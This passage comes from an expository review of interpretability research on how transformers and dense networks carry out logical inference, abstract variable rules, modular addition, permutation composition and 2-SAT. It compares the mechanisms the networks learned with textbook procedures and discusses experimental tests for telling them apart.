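The late layers also continued to use the truth values in the facts after most of the information had moved to the question. This effect was stronger for rules that the models found harder. However, the analysis covered only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after a change to one fact, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when reasoning fails. When the facts came first, these made up about 75% of the problems for Qwen3 but only 35% to 38% for the other two models.

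### Parts compared with rules

Modus ponens takes "D implies E" and "D" and returns "E". In Gemma-2-9B, three groups of attention heads share this step. One finds the implication that concludes E, another finds the fact about D, and a third selects what to write. The same heads also handle "A or B implies C". Likewise, the three kinds of head in the study by Chen and colleagues separate, move and retrieve information for all 11 rules.

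The models may still reason with rules. Many symbolic programs also consist mainly of a general procedure that searches for matching statements and reads the implications as stored data. To use modus ponens backwards, a program finds an implication with the conclusion to be proved and checks its condition. The heads in Gemma-2-9B together do much of this, so one could say that the whole circuit carries out the rule even though no single part does.

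Retrieval cannot fully explain how a model handles AND and OR. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false but "A or B" is true. A model that has retrieved both facts must still combine them differently for each operator. The question is whether these studies could have found the part of the model that combines them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that networks mostly do not carry out the inference steps that logic describes. They patched activations between prompts that had the same operator but differed in the truth value of one fact. Patching the activity at the word "or" could therefore change the answer only if that activity carried information about the fact. When the expression comes before the facts, it cannot carry this information, because a token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens. The activity at "or" is then identical in both prompts, so patching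 it must have no effect. When the facts came first, the researchers found almost no effect at operator tokens, but a weak effect is expected with this design whether or not the model has a unit for OR. The logic tasks of Han and colleagues had a similar limitation, because their paired prompts also kept the same connective.

The grouping of heads has a related limitation, because Chen and colleagues defined the groups by attention patterns that occur across rules. The losses in their ablation table are also averages over many problems. A head that mattered only for De Morgan's laws would therefore not form its own group, and ablating it would hardly change the average.

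### A test that could find an operator

Hong and colleagues changed only the operator in their experiments on Gemma-2-27B, which solves part of the problem. But if the answer changes after such a swap, the copied part could carry either the operator or the result of applying it. Swaps that also change the facts can tell these apart. Suppose the base prompt says that A is true and B is false and asks for "A and B", so the answer is false. The table gives the answer after copying a part from each of three other prompts.

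| Source of the copied part | If it carries the operator | If it carries the facts | If it carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B", both false | true | false | false |
| "A and B", both true | false | true | true |
| "A or B", only A true | true | false | true |

Each kind of part produces a different pattern, and a part with no effect leaves the answer false in all three rows. The third row corresponds to the test in Gemma-2-27B, which changed the operator but kept the facts the same. That test cannot distinguish a part that carries the operator from one that carries the result.

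A part that carries the result might still handle every operator. To show that it computes only AND, researchers would also have to remove it and find that the network gets worse at problems with "and" but not at problems with "or".

Such a search would also need to include the small dense networks inside the transformer's layers. Hong and colleagues found that these had little effect when the question changed, but left them running normally when testing whether the 13 heads were sufficient. The dense networks could therefore have combined the facts that the heads retrieved. Chen and colleagues found that the dense networks matter at particular stages, but they say it is still unknown whether the networks store facts, carry out Boolean operations specific to a rule, or combine the retrieved truth values only at the end.

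## Do networks learn variables and rules that apply to any value?

A network can store AND and OR as tables, but not an inference rule such as modus ponens, which has to work for any statements. To apply such a rule, the network needs variables and a way to track their current values.

Researchers often use simpler rules to test for variables. In the pattern ABA, the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. A network that has learned ABA as a rule should be able to apply it to tokens that never filled those positions in training, while one that has only memorised which tokens go where should fail.

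### Three stages in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, all built from random tokens. For instance, after "iac, ilege, iac" and "ptest, yi, ptest", the model should complete "ks, ixe" with "ks". It answered correctly 95% of the time. The model was trained to predict the next token, not on final answers alone.

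The researchers propose that three kinds of attention head do the work:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third item of each complete example. They find the earlier item that matches it and pass on that item's position rather than its identity, which marks the third item as an A or a B.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, collect these marks at the end of the prompt and predict whether the missing item is an A or a B.
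- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the token that fills this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

To separate variables from tokens, Yang and colleagues copied activations between prompts like these:

| Prompt | Rule in the examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ABA | ks, ixe | ks |
| Other rule | ABB | ixe, ks | ks |
| Other token | ABA | ixe, ks | ixe |

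The original and the other-rule prompt have the same answer, but "ks" is an A in one and a B in the other. Copying a head that carries the token therefore changes nothing, while copying one that carries the variable should change the original's answer to "ixe". With the other-token prompt, only a head that carries the token should change the answer.

The effects appeared where the researchers expected. Activations from the other-rule prompt changed the answer at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Activations from the other-token prompt changed it at the end of the prompt in later layers. The heads also mostly attended to the positions the account predicts.

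A third test compared the heads' outputs across prompts. A head's outputs should be similar whenever the variable is the same if the head represents variables, or whenever the token is the same if it represents tokens. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each prediction.

| Heads | Match with variables | Match with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
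| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the first two kinds still contained some information about the tokens. But a linear classifier trained to read the variable from these outputs was over 98% accurate on prompts made of entirely different tokens, so part of the output represents the variable the same way for any token.

Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left.

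### Replication in smaller models

Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. These models solved the task almost perfectly after ten examples. Four GPT-2 models did worse and showed weak evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The researchers suggest that networks acquire abstract reasoning only by developing symbolic mechanisms. The comparison is weak evidence that such mechanisms are necessary, because GPT-2 differs from the other families in many ways.

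Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3-4B. One experiment separates variables from values especially clearly. For each rule, Wessel averaged the outputs of Gemma's important heads over prompts with ten examples to get one fixed vector. Adding the ABA vector to prompts with no examples raised the share of answers that followed ABA from 1% to 86%. The vector was the same for every pair of tokens, so it could not contain the answer. When Wessel also removed the retrieval heads, the share fell to 13%, as expected if those heads supply the token.

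The variables were more abstract in Llama than in Gemma or Qwen. Wessel copied the activity of the induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In Llama, accuracy on ABA rose to 83% whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In Gemma, the improvement without shared tokens was only 69% as large as the improvement with them, and in Qwen it was only 52% as large. The heads in those two models seem to carry both the variable and information about particular tokens.

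### Training a network on the rule alone

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from random weights. The networks received one complete example and the first two tokens of another, and had to predict the missing token. The data did not label the rule or the variables.

Their main measure, the flip rate, tests whether one change to the network's activity can switch the rule. Let z be the activity at the third token, where the example turns out to be ABA or ABB. The researchers averaged z over 1,000 ABA prompts to get m_ABA, and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens to get m_ABB. For a new ABA prompt, they then changed z in every layer at once:

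z ← z − m_ABA + m_ABB

The input tokens stayed the same. The flip rate is the fraction of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. It can be high only if the same change means "B instead of A" for many different tokens.

Li and Webb measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%, and varied how diverse the training data were.

| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
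|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The first row is unsurprising, because networks trained on the fewest prompts memorised them and failed on new ones. The vocabulary result is more informative, because networks with 100 tokens solved new prompts despite their low flip rate. A small vocabulary also makes new prompts more similar to the training prompts. With 50 tokens, the two million training prompts cover almost a fifth of the roughly 11 million possible prompts, while 10,000 tokens allow about 20 quadrillion. The comparison between ten rules and two is harder to interpret, because the ten rules used patterns of five items and the two rules used patterns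 of three.

A low flip rate does not prove that a transformer has no general rule. The intervention changes activity only at the third token, so it would miss a rule if the network compares the tokens later, at the end of the prompt. Intermediate rates are also harder to interpret than rates near 100%, because a change that made the network choose at random between the two tokens of the unfinished example would flip about half of the answers.

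### Tokens in new roles

The last row of the table concerns what Li and Webb call role-token bias. At 100% bias, half of the tokens appear only as A during training and the other half only as B, so the third token alone is enough to identify the rule. If it belongs to the A group, the pattern must be ABA, and the network never has to compare it with the first two.

At test time, the researchers swapped the groups, so every token appeared in a role it had never had in training. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, although they were almost perfect when tokens kept their original roles. Networks with a larger vocabulary succeeded even at 100% bias, possibly because comparing tokens is easier to learn than the separate roles of thousands of tokens. Success on the swapped prompts is better evidence for a rule over variables than accuracy on ordinary test prompts, because a memorised role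 for each token would give the wrong answer.

The general solution can also appear late. Networks with 50 or 100 tokens started with a low flip rate, which rose sharply long after they had learned to give correct answers. With 50 tokens, the standard 12-layer network took about 6.5 times as long to reach a high flip rate as to reach high accuracy. A much smaller two-layer network already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the earlier, statistical solution. If so, limited capacity can favour a general rule, much as noise and sparsity penalties can favour modules.

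### Dense networks learn it too

Transformers have features that might make variables easier to learn. Li and Webb removed three of these, one at a time, in networks with 10,000 tokens. One version had separate weights for each position in its small dense networks. Another used the same projection for an attention head's queries, keys and values. These projections are normally separate, so the information a head uses to search can differ from the information it copies. Both versions had a flip rate of 100%, like the standard transformer. A third version, which replaced the usual comparison between queries and keys with a small learned network, averaged about 90%.

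They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a dense network without attention that received all the tokens at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, and with 10,000 tokens it applied the rules perfectly to tokens in new roles. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. A dense network can therefore learn to apply ABA and ABB to tokens in new roles when trained only to predict the missing token.

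The network's design still helped it by using the same list of numbers for a token at every position, and the same table to turn its output back into a token. The network did not have to learn that "ks" in the first position and "ks" in the third are the same token. There is also little evidence about how the network applies the rule, which the researchers describe as an open question. They changed the activity of whole layers, since a multilayer perceptron has no separate activity for each position.

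Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms come mainly from data diversity, not architecture. Their results support this for the transformer features they removed. But changing only the network's size raised the flip rate at convergence from 0% to 96%, so the design affects at least when the general solution appears.

### The same rule with different machinery

The small transformers had symbol abstraction heads in their first layer, but the researchers did not find the induction and retrieval heads of the large language models. The activity at the last position held both tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for each role. Later layers appeared to rotate these subspaces according to the rule, so that the correct token ended up where the output layer could read it. For example, if the output layer reads the subspace that first holds the B token, the network can leave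 the activity unchanged under the ABB rule and swap the two tokens under the ABA rule.

The evidence comes partly from classifiers trained on ABA prompts to detect whether the first token of the unfinished example was the answer. Li and Webb tested them on ABB prompts, where the first token is no longer the answer, and also trained classifiers on ABB prompts and tested them on ABA prompts. The classifiers' outputs always matched the token's role in the early layers and the correct answer from the eighth layer onwards. This shows that the representation changes from role to answer, but Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation itself.

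Two networks can thus apply the same rule through different operations. The tasks also differ, because the small network always receives one example of fixed length, while a language model must handle many kinds of prompts. Li and Webb suspect the missing heads develop only with more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

### Are these mechanisms symbolic?

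Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because the code for a variable is largely the same for all its values, and because the variable serves as a pointer to a value stored elsewhere. The experiments support both claims, but only for a very simple kind of variable. In ABA and ABB, "A" always means the first item and "B" the second. A network with one instruction to copy the first item and another to copy the second would pass most of these tests. Wessel similarly describes the task as essentially a three-column table with a copy operation.

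One can reply that a pointer to a position is a variable, since computers also store variables at addresses. The disagreement is then about how much a system must be able to do with its pointers to count as symbolic. Defenders of classical symbols, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, would ask for more than the ABA tasks require.

In a classical system, expressions can be nested, so the value of a variable can be a whole expression that contains further expressions. In the ABA experiments, every value is a single token, so no network had to use a completed pattern as the A of a larger one. McCoy and colleagues note that their way of combining elements with roles could represent nested structures, but they did not test this. Griffiths and colleagues add that people also fail on deeply nested sentences, perhaps because of limited memory, so a network's failures on such sentences would not prove that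 it lacks the rule.

**Explicit binding.** Yang and colleagues assume that the model links each variable to its token, but do not test how. Li and Webb tested binding with a second task, in which the network must answer "tall" after reading "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". In both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, changing the code for "first pair" to the code for "second pair" always switched the answer, even for names the researchers had not used to find the codes. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) used named variables in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Their transformer read programs in which a variable could equal a number or another variable, and had to trace a chain of up to four assignments to find a number. During training, it first guessed numbers at random, then favoured early assignments, and finally learned a systematic way to follow the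 chain. This is closer to what a classical system does, but because the chains had at most four steps, it is unclear whether the method works for chains of any length.

A general mechanism for variables should work for many rules. In Llama 3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly attention heads' importance for one rule correlated with their importance for another.

| Rules compared | Abstraction heads | Induction heads | Retrieval heads |
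|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Next and previous letter | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Antonym and synonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |

Between different tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.43. The model used the same three stages each time, but often with different heads. In the letter task, after the heads had retrieved the letter, the later dense layers also seemed to change it, such as from "k" to "l". There is therefore clearer evidence that the model reuses a general strategy than that it reuses particular parts.

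Even a system that met all three demands might be only approximately symbolic. McCoy and colleagues favour the view, which they call limitivism, that networks come close to symbol systems without implementing them exactly. When they edited the structure stored in a language model's activity, the model responded as expected about 90% of the time. Most of the networks they studied combine elements with roles systematically, but networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when it has only ever been a subject. One explanation they consider is that networks build systematic codes only for combinations that occurred in training.

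Li and Webb's networks could handle tokens in new roles when trained on a large vocabulary. But the same design learned a shortcut when trained on a smaller one, which fits Goodale and Mascarenhas's objection that a network's design does not guarantee systematic abilities.

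## Which operations do networks learn in place of the textbook ones?

Two networks can both apply the ABA rule correctly through different mechanisms. Such differences are easier to study in arithmetic and logic, because researchers can compare a trained network with explicit textbook procedures step by step.

### Addition by rotation

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because dividing 15 by 12 leaves 3. The textbook procedure adds the two numbers, then subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more.

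In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, with a loss on the final answer only. The network placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles, instead of using the textbook steps of adding the numbers and taking the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

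The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it has to add angles A and B through trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The point for 7 is (−0.87, −0.5) and the point for 8 is (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the first coordinate and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the second, and (0, 1) is the point for 3.

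The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the gap between the right answer and its neighbours would be less than 0.002. Adding circles with different spacing widens the gap. If a second clock circle has steps of 150°, 2 and 4 score −0.87 on it. The total over both circles is then 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The trained network used five circles, each with its own frequency.

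Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with trigonometric formulas without changing accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly worsened the predictions, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%.

The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised their answers, but at first it failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs became nearly perfect only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. The rotation mechanism had formed gradually before then, alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, then removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

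Networks can learn this kind of solution without attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons in a two-layer dense network. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace these neurons to the statistics of the training data, which take the form of shifts around a circle. These shifts can be split into waves of different frequencies, so the network can learn each frequency almost independently. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself need not settle on one frequency.

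### The pizza algorithm

The trigonometric identities require multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do but ReLU neurons cannot do directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that transformers whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally learned a method that avoids this multiplication. They call it the pizza algorithm, and they call the method Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm.

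The pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 7 and 8, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), at an angle of 225°. Doubling the angle gives 450° again, and therefore 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, which doubles to the same 90°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values,

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|,

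and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

Numbers on opposite sides of the circle are a problem because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produced weak signals. Combining circles on which different pairs were nearly opposite compensated for this. The network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

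Because of this weakness, the pizza method's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. On isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in one network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Networks with stronger attention were more likely to learn the clock, while those with wider layers were more likely to learn the pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

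### One algorithm or several?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. The researchers grouped hidden neurons by frequency and studied each group's activity before the ReLU. In a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, two directions explained more than 99% of a group's activity, and the activity formed the same disc as in a pizza network. Dense networks that received the two numbers' codes side by side kept the points for the two numbers separate. Adding the points turns this arrangement into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both as versions of one solution.

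Their result undermines the claim that the clock network adds angles before its hidden layer, but the clock and pizza networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly small changes to the two inputs' codes affected the output, and found a similarity of 99% in their pizza network and 33% in their clock network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description that covers both. It compares the networks with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular problem into smaller ones. For example, to add 7 and 8 modulo 12, one can find the remainder of the sum modulo 3, which is 0, and modulo 4, which is 3. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be divided exactly in this way. Instead, each frequency picks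 out a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is in all the sets. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in dense networks and transformers with up to four layers. Because the description is broad enough to fit all these networks, it gives less detail about the operations in any one of them.

### Combining permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone by fixed rules. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five items form another. Order matters in this second group, since applying permutation τ and then σ can give a different result from applying σ and then τ.

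Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, a generalisation of adding angles. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment using dense networks with one hidden layer and instead found neurons that sort permutations into cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is a set of permutations that all send one item to the same place.

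Suppose the network must determine whether the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5. This happens when τ sends 1 to some place z and σ sends z to 5. A neuron can receive one number that depends on where τ sends 1, and the negative of the number assigned to the place that σ sends to 5. If the two places match, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise, the sum is positive or negative. A ReLU neuron detects only positive sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative ones. Twenty-five such tests, one for each item and place, identify any permutation of five items.

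If this account is right and only a sum of zero matters, replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should help, because one neuron could then detect both kinds of mismatch. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, and accuracy stayed at 100% while the loss fell. Reversing the signs for only one of the two permutations reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both did no harm. They also showed that counting shared cosets produces output scores that correlate with those of matrix multiplication, so the correlation is not evidence for one account over the other.

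*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) partly reconciled the two earlier explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the matrices describe how permutations move a small set of learned vectors among themselves, like rotations and reflections that exchange the corners of a tetrahedron. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running every input. For permutations of five items, the method was three times as fast as checking all inputs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. The weaker bounds for the remaining networks suggest that this explanation is incomplete too.

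*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of how such features form to all finite groups. Knowing which features form may still not be enough to identify the algorithm, since Stander et al. and Chughtai et al. saw the same features but inferred different operations from them.

### Deciding whether a formula can be true

The 2-SAT problem comes closer to formal reasoning. A formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins two literals (variables or their negations) with OR. The task is to decide whether any assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true.

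Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, each with ten clauses and at most five variables, and labeled each only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head in the first layer and four in the second, that reached 99.76% accuracy on formulas not used in training.

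The standard algorithm turns each clause into two implications. If "x₀ or x₁" is true and x₀ is false, x₁ must be true, and vice versa. The algorithm then follows chains of implications, which amounts to applying modus ponens repeatedly. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable implies its own negation and the negation implies the variable. The trained network did something else, as this three-clause formula illustrates:

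(x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₁)

| Step | Implication graph | Trained network's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the implications: ¬x₀→x₁, ¬x₁→x₀, ¬x₀→¬x₁, x₁→x₀, x₀→x₁, ¬x₁→¬x₀ | Collect the two literals of each clause |
| 2 | Follow the chains: ¬x₀→x₁→x₀ and ¬x₁→x₀→x₁, so both variables must be true | Try the assignments: 00 fails the first clause, 01 the second and 10 the third, but 11 passes |
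| 3 | Check for a contradiction: neither x₀ nor x₁ implies its own negation | Check whether any assignment passed |
| Answer | satisfiable | satisfiable |

The first layer collects each clause at the position of its second literal. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments. All 34 raise the score for "satisfiable", and strong activity in any one of them is enough to produce that answer, so the output works like an OR. Many of the neurons respond to several of the 32 possible assignments, and some become less active when a certain assignment makes the formula true.

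Trying every assignment is practical for five variables, but each added variable doubles the number of assignments, so 20 variables have about a million. The implication algorithm's work grows only in proportion to the number of variables and clauses.

### Four axioms for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues tested their account against four axioms. They divided the network and the proposed algorithm into matching steps, then defined one function to translate activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another to translate the symbols back.

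- **Prefix equivalence:** Running the algorithm from the input up to a given step produces the same symbols as translating the network's activations at that step.
- **Component equivalence:** A single step of the algorithm, given symbols translated from the network, produces the network's next symbols.
- **Prefix replaceability:** Replacing the network up to a given step with the algorithm leaves the final answer the same.
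- **Component replaceability:** Replacing only one step leaves the final answer the same.

The axioms also cover everything up to a given step, because testing only single steps could miss small errors that accumulate. The table gives upper estimates of how often the account failed. For these parts, the prefix and component tests gave the same results.

| Part of the account | Internal symbols differ | Final answer changes after replacement |
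|---|---|---|
| Collecting clauses | less than 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Neurons described by decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons described as ORs of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simpler description of the neurons preserved the answers better but matched the neurons' activity less well, so judging the descriptions only by whether they could replace the neurons would have favoured the less faithful one. The internal test is strict, because a formula counts as a failure if the description mispredicts any of the 34 neurons. The account is still incomplete. When a neuron was supposed to be active, the researchers had to set its activity well above the threshold they used to detect activity; otherwise, replacement changed up to 25% of the answers. The decision trees also describe when each neuron responds but not how the weights combine the clauses, so they do not show where the network computes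 the AND.

The same axioms supported the rotation account of Nanda and colleagues only when Palumbo and colleagues ignored differences that could not affect the answer. When they compared the intermediate values rounded to one decimal place, the account failed on every input.

Training a network on the textbook steps does not guarantee that it learns a general procedure either. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on solutions to a harder problem with three literals per clause. The solutions included each assumption, deduction and correction. The models handled new kinds of formula with the same number of variables, but struggled with formulas that had a different number of variables.

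### Shortcuts through a sequence

An automaton reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. For example, to find the parity of a string of bits, it starts in the state "even" and switches state at every 1. A string of length T takes T steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that far fewer than T layers are enough.

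One shortcut combines neighbouring steps in parallel. For 10110100, the parities of the four pairs are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Combining these in pairs gives 1 and 1, and combining those gives 0, so the number of 1s is even. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and for a sequence of length T the number of rounds grows like log T. The method works for any automaton with a fixed set of states, because one can combine the effects of two successive symbols without knowing the starting state.

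An even shorter solution for parity is to count the 1s and look up whether the count is odd. Attention can do the counting by averaging over all positions, and a dense layer can store the lookup table. But about 99.7% of random 20-bit strings contain between 4 and 16 ones, so a network trained on them may learn a table that is wrong for a string with 19 ones. Switching state at each 1 would handle that string easily. Liu, Ash and colleagues found this kind of brittleness in trained transformers, whose accuracy fell when the mix of symbols changed or the strings became longer. Their main experiments gave a target for the state after every symbol, and even these intermediate labels did not prevent the shortcuts.

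### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic through next-token prediction, and their methods look less like a single procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced much of several models' arithmetic to a small set of neurons that each follow a simple heuristic. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For 47 + 38, one neuron might favour answers from 80 to 89 and another answers that end in 5, and only 85 fits both. They found that combinations of these heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy and were already its main source early in training.

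Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models store numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and argue that they add by a version of the clock algorithm. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one that estimates the size of a sum and one that determines its last digit (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

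These findings may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could be responding to a position on a circle with ten numbers, and one that favours answers in the eighties could be responding to a position along the line. If so, whether the model has an algorithm or a collection of heuristics depends on how regularly the neurons cover all the numbers. Gaps in that coverage would cause errors on particular ranges of inputs.

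### Telling the cases apart

A network can give correct answers in three ways. It can compute the function by the specified procedure. It can follow an equivalent algorithm, which gives the same answers through different operations, as the network that used De Morgan's law did. Or it can merely approximate the function on familiar inputs.

| Possibilities to separate | Test |
|---|---|
| Specified procedure or equivalent algorithm | Change an internal value for which the two predict different results |
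| Equivalent algorithm or approximation | Check every input, prove correctness for all of them, or try inputs on which a suspected shortcut should fail |
| Specified procedure or approximation | Try such inputs first, then change internal values if the answers are still right |

Changing a network's internals can show whether it uses the specified procedure or an equivalent algorithm, which its answers alone cannot show. Only the assignment 11 satisfies the three-clause formula. If a network tries assignments, silencing every neuron that responds to 11 should make it answer "unsatisfiable". A network that follows implications would have no such neurons, but erasing the link from ¬x₀ to x₁ would break one of its chains of implications. The test depends on correctly matching neurons to values, and several explanations can fit the same intervention results.

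New inputs are the better test for an approximation, but they have to differ from the training data in a way that makes the approximation fail. A network that counts ones would rarely fail on more random strings of 20 bits, but it might fail on a string of 19 ones. For addition modulo 113, researchers can check all 12,769 pairs. Early in training, the network of Nanda and colleagues was an approximation, right on the pairs it had seen and wrong on most others, but it later learned an equivalent algorithm.

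The answer also depends on which inputs the function should cover. Trying every assignment is a correct algorithm for formulas with five variables, though the network makes a few errors. The implication algorithm works for any number of variables, but the network has no token for a sixth, so it has not learned 2-SAT in general.
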